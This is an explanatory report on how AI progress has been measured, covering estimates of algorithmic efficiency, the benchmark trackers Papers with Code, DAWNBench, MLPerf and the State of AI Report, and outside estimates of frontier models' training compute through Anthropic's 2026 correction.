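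An MIT team that included Neil Thompson, a co-author of Epoch's language study, tested the assumption by experiment. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the team first removed modern features one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. Together, all of them, including the transformer design itself, produced a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

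Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team had not tested, the total was under 100-fold, far below Epoch's 22,000-fold.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

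352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of size and data) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, was a 3,360-fold gain over 11 years. That is about 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months, which is within the original interval from Epoch's study. The gains from the transformer and from Chinchilla both grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

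The two teams therefore agree fairly well on how fast efficiency improved for the largest models, but differ on what would have happened if compute had stopped growing. On the MIT figures, a developer who kept using 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips under Moore's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that gains independent of scale are only about 9% a year.

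The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of these models would grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs trained with the same compute. The rate would be zero relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models have the same twofold advantage over them at every scale.

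OpenAI's fixed target is more useful than Epoch's criticism implied. The 44-fold gain applies only to one fairly easy task, but Hernandez and Brown observed it directly, at the scale they reported it for. Epoch's larger figures cover a wider range of models, but part of the gain may disappear at a different scale.

### The limits of small experiments

The MIT experiments were very small. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's total. According to Epoch AI, the team used less than 10^17 FLOP for its LSTMs, so its conclusions about 2023 required extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. After speaking with Gundlach, Ho concluded that the experiments were small because the team lacked compute.

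Small errors in the slope of such a curve become large errors at its end. An earlier version of the MIT study had accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, about twice the later figure. The team also acknowledged that it might have found a better way to scale up LSTMs by tuning them more thoroughly at every size.

Researchers outside the large laboratories were at a disadvantage. They could have repeated OpenAI's image study, which needed little compute, but testing whether a gain holds at today's scale means training old and new designs with enormous amounts of compute, which only a few companies can do. Outsiders mostly had to compare models that companies had chosen to train, so they faced the selection problem that Whitfill described. However, they covered hundreds of models and published uncertainty ranges that showed how little could be concluded from the data.

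Ho accepted that scale explained part of the measured progress, but thought better data might explain more of it. Developers filter their training text more carefully than they used to, and some train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks like progress in efficiency.

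Evidence from more recent models supports him. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among large developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Smaller models had therefore improved quickly, though even they used thousands of times as much compute as the MIT experiments. For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance.

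The same study also shows that treating all developers as equal is unrealistic. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for release date and developer, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom.

The MIT result may not be a reliable guide to future progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favor large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better in small training runs. The history of the LSTM and the transformer cannot show how successful that search would be.

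### Current estimates

Epoch's main recent estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its researchers were co-authors, so the estimate isn't entirely an outside one.

Individual tests of AI quickly become too easy, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then used this equation:

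capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta. Meta had used the same methods and data within each family, so differences in algorithms could not distort the comparison as they might have in the 2024 study. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

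yearly gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but the LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20-fold. The team was suspicious of the highest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and gave an overall range of 1- to 50-fold. It still assumed that gains were the same at every scale because it had too little data to test this.

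An even higher estimate comes from measuring how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts with the first model to reach a given capability and tracks how much less compute later models use to match it. It estimates that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison.

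The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models since 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
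| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | none given for the yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a fixed capability | 16- to 60-fold | not comparable |

Most of these figures leave out much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers publish little about how much compute this stage uses. In 2026, Ho's best guess with post-training included was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2- and 50-fold. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

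By 2025, Amodei was head of Anthropic and had access to much better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his estimate from that year: "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year."

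## What did Papers with Code, MLPerf and the State of AI Report measure?

Papers with Code collected test scores from published AI papers. MLPerf measured how quickly computer systems could train a fixed model, and the State of AI Report summarized each year's AI research, business and politics in a slide deck. None belonged to OpenAI, but all three had close ties to the industry. Facebook owned Papers with Code for most of its existence, chip and cloud companies supplied most of MLPerf's results, and an investor in AI companies wrote the State of AI Report.

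### A wiki for test scores

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded Atlas ML, the company behind Papers with Code, in 2018. The website linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked the results on leaderboards. Each leaderboard covered one task, one dataset and one measure of performance, such as the share of ImageNet photographs that a model labels correctly on its first guess.

*Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (Tian, 2019) describes how Papers with Code worked just after it had added more than 500 leaderboards. Most of the data came from the site's own annotators, but anyone could edit a page, and the site kept the earlier versions. An open license allowed others to copy the data. The group that became Epoch later used the site to find models for its compute dataset.

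Facebook bought Papers with Code at the end of 2019. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reports that the site joined the company's AI division that December, and Entrepreneur First also dates the purchase to 2019.

By then, researchers were publishing papers faster than people could enter the results by hand. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that Stojnic, Taylor and their co-authors wrote to help. The program found tables of results in a paper, worked out what each number measured and matched it to a leaderboard. In a test on about 2,000 leaderboards, 37% of the results it extracted were completely correct, and it found only 23% of those it should have found. The site therefore had people review the program's suggestions.

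Reviewers could check whether a number matched the paper, but this did not show whether the paper was right. Kardas and colleagues cited ten language-model papers submitted to a 2018 conference, each comparing its own model with an older one. The papers' scores for the best older model differed by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can make a new method look better by choosing a weak older model or training it poorly, and a leaderboard that copies their results does not correct for this.

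### How to build a record series

ImageNet was one of the site's best-known leaderboards. OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*, from a community replacement for the site, has a similar list, probably based on the original data. To turn it into a record series, one sorts the models by date and keeps each one that scored higher than all earlier models. From mid-2019 to mid-2022, this leaves six:

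| Date listed | Model | First guess correct | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | 829 million |
| 11 November 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 480 million |
| 18 March 2020 | FixEfficientNet-L2 | 88.5% | 480 million |
| 23 March 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 480 million |
| 10 March 2022 | Model soups | 90.98% | 2,440 million |
| 4 May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 2,100 million |

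Most of the apparent two-year pause in progress after March 2020 comes from errors in the list. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, dates the 90.2% result to January 2021. The earlier date is probably that of the paper's first version, which did not yet include the higher score. With the later date, a model called SAM would have held the record from October 2020, at 88.61%.

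The list also lacks two records from 2021, both set by Google researchers. *Scaling Vision Transformers* reported a score of 90.45% in June, and a revised version of *CoAtNet* added a score of 90.88% in September. With these results added and the date corrected, the list shows a fairly steady series of small improvements instead of a two-year pause.

Some of the improvements are too small to mean much. ImageNet's standard test for such comparisons has 50,000 images, so the difference between 90.98% and 91.0% is about ten images. Researchers also have the correct answers for those images and can use them to choose between versions of a model, so a slightly higher score may partly reflect how many versions they tried.

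The scores alone also don't show differences in training data. The AI Index separates models trained only on ImageNet's training images from those that used additional images. In early 2021 the best scores were 86.5% without extra data and 90.2% with it. OpenCodePapers lists three versions of MaxViT-L, a Google network, tested at the same image resolution. The version trained only on ImageNet scored 86.4%. Training on a larger public collection raised this to 88.32%, and training on JFT, Google's private collection, raised it to 89.12%. Extra data therefore added up to 2.7 percentage points to the score of the same design, more than the gain from Noisy Student to CoCa.

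Facebook researchers developed two of the six record holders, FixResNeXt-101 and FixEfficientNet-L2, and Facebook owned Papers with Code when they published the second. This was a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it affected the ranking, and anyone could check a score against the paper and correct it. Facebook's control over the site's staff and budget mattered more than this conflict.

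### Missing and mistaken results

Most leaderboards received much less attention than ImageNet. A team led from the Medical University of Vienna analyzed 3,765 Papers with Code benchmarks for images and language (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*). Only 51% had results from at least three different dates, so nearly half had too few results to show a trend.

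The team also estimated how many record results the site had missed. It chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. In a random sample of 365 of the citing papers, 14 reported a new record:

14 ÷ 365 × 7,595 ≈ 291 papers with record results

Papers with Code had record results from 95 papers, about a third of the estimated total. Because the sample contained only 14 such papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to just over half. Ott and colleagues considered this coverage good enough for studying thousands of benchmarks together. But on a single leaderboard, a few missing papers can shift the date of a record by months or make progress seem to pause when it didn't, as in the ImageNet list.

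A higher number is better for some measures, such as accuracy, and worse for others, such as error rate. The team found that the site treated 662 measures consistently but marked another 87 as better when higher on some leaderboards and better when lower on others. Anyone who calculated records automatically from those 87 could have mistaken the worst result for the best. The team corrected the inconsistencies by hand.

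Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024) give an example of such errors in *Efficient Performance Tracking*. A 2018 paper on labeling words in sentences reported results on six tests. Its page on Papers with Code left out the German, Spanish and Dutch results and assigned another result to the wrong dataset, so only two of the six were listed correctly.

A complete leaderboard can also be hard to interpret. If the record stops rising, researchers may have run out of ideas, lost interest in the test or come close to the highest possible score. Of the 1,079 record series that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then leveled off, and 241 stayed almost flat before a late jump. A forecaster who saw only the flat part of a series could not have known whether a jump would follow.

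### The site closes

According to Coursera, an online education company, Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, but its data stayed public. The site's web address then led to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face.

A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News (2026) claimed to have handled Facebook's purchase of Papers with Code and managed the site's team afterward. The commenter wrote that Facebook had abandoned the original mission and let the site "rot". The person's identity is unconfirmed, but the complaint is consistent with the site's closure.

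In the same thread, an engineer at Hugging Face introduced a new version of the site. He used AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards, and for now he checked the results himself. These checks matter because models find the right score less reliably than the name of the test. When Şahinuç and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, about 90% of the tasks it named were correct, but only 70% of the scores. Newer models are probably better at this. Like the original, the new site depends on a company, but the open license lets others make their own copies, as OpenCodePapers appears to have done.

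### DAWNBench and the cost of speed

Papers with Code recorded how well models performed, but not how much time or money it took to train them. Researchers at Stanford University had started a competition to measure both in 2017. Contestants in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* trained a model to a fixed level of performance and reported how long it took and how much the computers cost to rent. For ImageNet, the correct label had to be among a model's five best guesses for at least 93% of the test images.

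Cloud companies took most of the top places in the final ranking for ImageNet training time. The Chinese company Alibaba came first, at 2 minutes 38 seconds, and Huawei came second and third. A team from the Pentagon's technology office and fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, came fourth. The team had needed about 18 minutes in September 2018, using 16 machines rented from Amazon.

Alibaba also won the ranking for cost, with a run that used one machine and cost $7.43. Its run on 16 machines of the same type cost $14.42. If both runs paid the same hourly price, the single machine took about 22 minutes:

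16 machines × 2.63 minutes × ($7.43 ÷ $14.42) ≈ 22 minutes

Using 16 times as many machines made training about eight times as fast and roughly doubled the cost. That choice helps in a ranking by time but hurts in one by cost. Alibaba itself set the rental prices used to calculate its costs.

The apparent fall in training costs depends on the starting point. The AI Index's 2021 report compares $7.43 with an entry from October 2017 that cost about $1,100, which makes training about 150 times cheaper. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) starts from a different entry from the same month, which took more than 13 days and cost $2,323. Compared with that entry, training at $7.43 would be more than 300 times cheaper.

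The Stanford team helped create MLPerf and stopped accepting DAWNBench entries on 27 March 2020 so that the field would have one main competition.

### How MLPerf works

Google, Baidu, Intel, AMD and researchers from several universities introduced MLPerf in May 2018. Its training competition has a set of tasks, each with a dataset and a required score. Contestants train a model from scratch, and their result is the time it takes to reach that score. Because this time varies by chance, they repeat the training several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest.

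Contestants can enter one of two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the same model in nearly the same way, so the results mainly compare chips, networks and software. In the open division, contestants may change the model or the training method, but they must use the same data and reach the same score. Most companies enter the closed division, which usually produces the published records.

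The companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the times with their code and training logs. Other contestants review the submissions before publication and can challenge anything that seems to break the rules. Nvidia, Google and Intel compete for the same customers, so each has reason to find mistakes in the others' entries. This is a stricter check than Papers with Code had, but the reviewers all belong to the same industry, and they also help choose the tests and write the rules.

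The nonprofit MLCommons has run the MLPerf competition since December 2020. Its members include universities, smaller firms and most of the large chip and cloud companies, whose fees help fund the competition. The results and code are public.

Participation in MLPerf is voluntary, so a company can stay away or enter only the tests on which its chips do well. A company that stays away may have slow chips or may not want to spend its engineers' time on the tests. The ranking by time also leaves out the price of a system.

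### Faster chips or more of them?

The best ImageNet time in MLPerf's first three rounds fell from 6.2 minutes to less than one. The table uses figures from the AI Index's 2021 report and multiplies the time by the number of chips:

| Round | Best time | Chips | Chips × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 6.2 minutes | 640 | about 4,000 |
| Mid-2019 | 1.3 minutes | 1,024 | about 1,300 |
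| July 2020 | 47 seconds | 4,096 | about 3,200 |

Training became about eight times as fast between MLPerf's first and third rounds, but the winning system in the third round had 6.4 times as many chips as the winner in the first. Each chip therefore did only about 1.2 times as much useful work per minute.

However, the figure of 47 seconds is probably wrong. MLPerf publishes times in decimal minutes, and the AI Index seems to have misread them twice. Its 2019 report gives that year's best time as 1 minute 28 seconds, while its 2021 report gives 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds. An original figure of 1.28 minutes would explain both. Likewise, the 47 seconds may have been 0.47 minutes, or 28 seconds. Training would then have become 13 times as fast, and each chip would have done about twice as much work.

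Even that comparison is rough, because the 2018 record came from Nvidia's GPUs and the later two from Google's TPUs, and the two kinds of chip are not equivalent. MLPerf also raised the required accuracy slightly after the first round, so the later times understate the improvement.

With either figure for 2020, the winning system used more chip time than the 2019 winner. ImageNet training is too small a job to fully use thousands of chips, so adding more makes it faster but leaves some of their capacity unused. The AI Index's 2019 report also joined MLPerf's 2019 time to DAWNBench's older times, although the two competitions required different levels of accuracy. This made the fall in training time since 2017 look larger than it was in DAWNBench alone, where the record in mid-2019 was 2 minutes 43 seconds.

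System size was just as important in 2023. In June, MLPerf introduced a test that runs part of the training of a model of GPT-3's size. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave finished it in 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100 chips. In November, Nvidia finished it in 3.9 minutes on 10,752 H100s. The second run was 2.8 times as fast with three times as many chips, so the improvement came entirely from a larger system. It did show that Nvidia could connect that many chips with little loss of speed, a task Lohn and Musser had considered a major obstacle.

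MLPerf's records therefore combine better chips, better software and larger systems, and they leave out most progress in model design. OpenAI's efficiency study compared different network designs and ignored hardware speed, so it measured nearly the opposite. A researcher who wants to know how much chips have improved can compare MLPerf entries that used the same number of chips, since the competition publishes every entry, not just the fastest.

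### The State of AI Report

Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, was his main co-author until 2022 and left to lead the British government's AI taskforce in 2023. The report is a free deck of well over 100 slides about research, business, politics and, since 2022, safety.

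The authors choose what to include without a fixed rule, such as a required test score or number of citations. They ask outside experts to review the slides and usually link to the original papers or news reports, so readers can check most individual claims but not what the authors left out. Benaich and Hogarth both invested in AI start-ups and disclosed that they had stakes in some of the companies they discussed. An investor may find a promising young company more newsworthy than others would, even without intending to promote it.

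In 2022 the State of AI Report added the Compute Index, which counts Nvidia A100 chips in large clusters run by companies, cloud providers and governments, and research papers that mention each type of chip. The cluster figures come mostly from public announcements, so they miss systems that companies have not disclosed and may include chips not yet installed.

The paper counts measure popularity among researchers, not computing power. In the first edition, Nvidia's chips were used in 78 times as many papers as Google's TPUs. But Google trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, on 6,144 TPUs, and the PaLM paper counts the same as a paper about a student's experiment on one Nvidia GPU.

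Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next 12 months, which the authors score a year later. They judged four of their eight predictions from 2021 to be correct, including that DeepMind would make a major breakthrough in the physical sciences. They were wrong that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion and that a large company would buy one of five AI chip start-ups. They also predicted that JAX, Google's programming tool for AI, would grow from 1% to 5% of new code projects on Papers with Code, but its share stayed below 1%.

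The State of AI Report deserves credit for publishing its misses, but readers can't infer much about the authors' skill from a score of four out of eight. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell whether the authors expected to be right half the time. Some predictions were also much easier to score than others. ASML's market value is easy to look up, but the authors had to decide for themselves what counted as a major breakthrough.

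### Three small compute databases

None of these trackers regularly recorded the training compute of individual models. By early 2022, three smaller projects were collecting these or related figures, and Sevilla and colleagues merged parts of all three into the dataset that Epoch later maintained.

Neil Thompson's team at MIT developed Computer Progress from its 2020 study. It recorded performance and training compute on a few common tests, which made it useful for measuring how much results improved with extra compute. LightOn, a French company that made light-based processors and trained its own language models, ran the Akronomicon, a public leaderboard of very large models. AI Tracker, a project by Edouard Harris and others, described what recent models could do.

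The three projects covered different things, so their owners had little to lose by sharing. The merger gave Epoch's dataset more models and a way to compare estimates. Some of the figures had first passed through a company with an interest in large models, but readers could check the notes that Sevilla and colleagues attached to each estimate.

### Ownership and openness

A tracker's owner did not always have the most influence over its figures. Facebook could close Papers with Code, but researchers around the world supplied the scores. MLCommons, a nonprofit, depends on the companies it ranks for both money and results. Benaich takes most of the facts in the State of AI Report from public sources, but he and his co-authors decide which ones to include.

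| Tracker | What it tracks | Owner or operator | Source of the figures | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code, 2018–2025 | Test scores | Atlas ML, then Facebook | Published papers, entered by staff and users | Data, under a license that allows copying |
| DAWNBench, 2017–2020 | Time and cost of training and running models | Stanford University | Contestants, mostly cloud companies at the top | Results and links to the entries' sources |
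| MLPerf, since 2018 | Training time for a fixed task | MLCommons, since 2020 | Competing companies, which review one another | Results, rules and code |
| State of AI Report, since 2018 | Research, business, politics, safety and chip counts | Nathan Benaich and Air Street Capital | Public sources chosen by the authors | Slides and most sources |
| Computer Progress | Performance and training compute | Thompson's team at MIT | Published papers | Public website |
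| Akronomicon | Very large models | LightOn | Published papers and announcements | Public leaderboard |
| AI Tracker | Capabilities of recent models | Edouard Harris and others | Published papers and announcements | Public website |

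## How did outsiders measure models once labs stopped disclosing compute?

When AI companies stopped publishing training compute, outsiders estimated it from reported chip counts, executives' remarks about cost and the models' test scores. For GPT-4, the estimates from these sources agree to within a factor of two or three. Estimates for many later models could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

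### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the model's scores on dozens of exams but omits its size, hardware, training compute, training method and how the dataset was built. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. The company planned to share more details with outside experts, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

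Compute still had a central place in the report. Soon after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to them:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI scaled the compute axis of its chart so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see that a smaller model used, say, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how many operations either model took. In 2018, by contrast, OpenAI had charted its own Dota bot's compute in petaflop/s-days.

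One early attempt to work backward from the chart shows how little it revealed. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the chart with OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and arrived at about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter for each token, that would be 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 100 times Epoch's later estimate. The paper also questioned where OpenAI could have found so much text. It suggested that a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens was more realistic, which implies at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the first figure.

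### A worked estimate for GPT-4

Better clues emerged later, and with them anyone could use OpenAI's 2018 method of multiplying chips by time. Unconfirmed reports put the number of chips at about 25,000 A100s. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives Epoch's estimate that training took 90 to 100 days. With the A100's peak speed at 16 bits and the 33% utilization that OpenAI had assumed in 2018, the calculation is:

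25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 33% ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate matches Epoch's published figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It ranges from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP if utilization was between 30 and 50% and training took 90 to 100 days.

That range is narrow only because the calculation treats the number of chips as known. If OpenAI had used half as many, the true figure would be half as large, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Lohn's range of 1.4 to 4.1 × 10^25, based on OpenAI's stated spending, is a useful check. Unlike OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet, the two ranges are not fully independent, because both assume A100 chips and similar utilization.

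The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is therefore probably off by no more than a factor of 2 to 3, the accuracy OpenAI had aimed for when papers still gave details. Estimates for other models may be less accurate, because few have attracted as many leaks or as much attention.

### Models with fewer clues

Epoch AI now labels each estimate in its dataset by how far off it could be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30, in either direction. Since June 2024, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be within a factor of about 2.

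The true figure behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could thus be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. When compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 30 misplaces a model on the trend by about two years.

Epoch AI's figures for three Claude models, which Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025, rest on three different kinds of evidence:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
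|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Anthropic had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with very different amounts of compute. If a company spent $40 million renting H100 chips at $4 an hour and used 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would get about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it instead spent $80 million at $2 an hour, used 50% of the peak speed and trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, it would get 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times as much. Epoch estimated that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

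Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, even when the company has disclosed nothing. They use the scores of models with known compute to work out how much a typical model would need to perform as well. The estimate will be too high if the developer has unusually good algorithms or data, because its models need less compute to reach the same scores. Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency, so the error could be large. These estimates also can't be used to measure algorithmic progress, because they depend on an assumption about how efficient the model is.

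Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 by comparing it with earlier models. It thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used about as much compute as GPT-4, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, had almost certainly used more. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Any error in the figures for the earlier models carries over to the figure for Opus 4.

Physical evidence can help outsiders estimate the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated the compute for one OpenAI run, apparently for GPT-4.5, using its analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, along with an outside estimate. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the training time at 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low values gives 86 million chip-hours, and multiplying the two high values gives 396 million. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Satellite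 images can show a building's size and how much cooling it has, but analysts still have to work out which chips were inside and how many of them the company used for one model.

A company's total spending is a poor guide to how much compute it used to train a single model. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at $2 an hour and 40% utilization, would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

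Changes in training have made compute harder to estimate from outside. According to Epoch AI, developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which covers everything afterward. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute on post-training. Outsiders who multiply parameters by tokens of text miss that compute. Epoch also thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. If so, a company's newest and most capable model is not necessarily the one that took the most compute to train.

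### Requests and duties to disclose

Two months after GPT-4 came out, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu of Epoch published *Please Report Your Compute*, an appeal to researchers, in a computer science magazine. Reporting compute takes a developer almost no effort, since it knows which chips it used and for how long. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's compute on purpose, and an appeal to good scientific practice did not address either of its reasons.

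Governments, unlike independent researchers, could require developers to disclose information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute for regulators, with exceptions for some open models. Developers must also notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This information goes to regulators rather than the public, so it does not give Epoch figures for its dataset.

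More recent proposals would measure how a company divides its computing power, rather than the size of one training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips and publish the totals. The public could then see what share goes to making models more capable and what share to serving customers. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to mislabel their work, but they think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

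Anthropic has begun to publish similar information voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on how the company allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

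### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-laws paper, provided a rare check on the outside estimates. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The next day, a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted a further remark that many had used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the Foresight team's research at OpenAI, confirmed on Twitter that the figures included post-training.

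Outsiders' estimates would err in this direction if they were based on test scores and Anthropic's algorithms were better than average. The size of the error is unknown because Kaplan gave an upper limit for "most" models, not a figure for each. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 now looks somewhat high. If it is right, some later and more capable Opus models probably took less compute than Opus 4. That is possible, as GPT-5 suggests, but a true figure below 10^26 would also be well within Epoch's stated range.

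Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, publicly revised his estimate of the compute Anthropic used for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, using about 50,000 H100s and 8-bit numbers. After Kaplan's statement, he thought 25,000 H100s and 16-bit numbers more likely. Half as many chips at half the speed would do a quarter of the work in the same time, or about 7.5 × 10^25 operations. He also had to change his assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins and how efficiently its chips ran, on which he had partly based his original guess. His first set of assumptions was wrong even though it had fitted the public evidence, as had several others.

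Errors of this size matter less for the long-term trend than for individual models. Suppose estimates for the largest language models were accurate in 2020 but drifted steadily upward until they were three times too high in 2026. The true growth rate would then be about 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the doubling time 5.8 months instead of 5.2. But a threefold error can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. An error that large would have put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below the threshold in Biden's order. backslashN considered this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large amounts of compute.

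In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pre-training loss since GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they understood and monitored their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response. OpenAI was again publishing a measurement of AI progress, more than six years after its efficiency study, but this time outsiders lacked the data to reproduce it.

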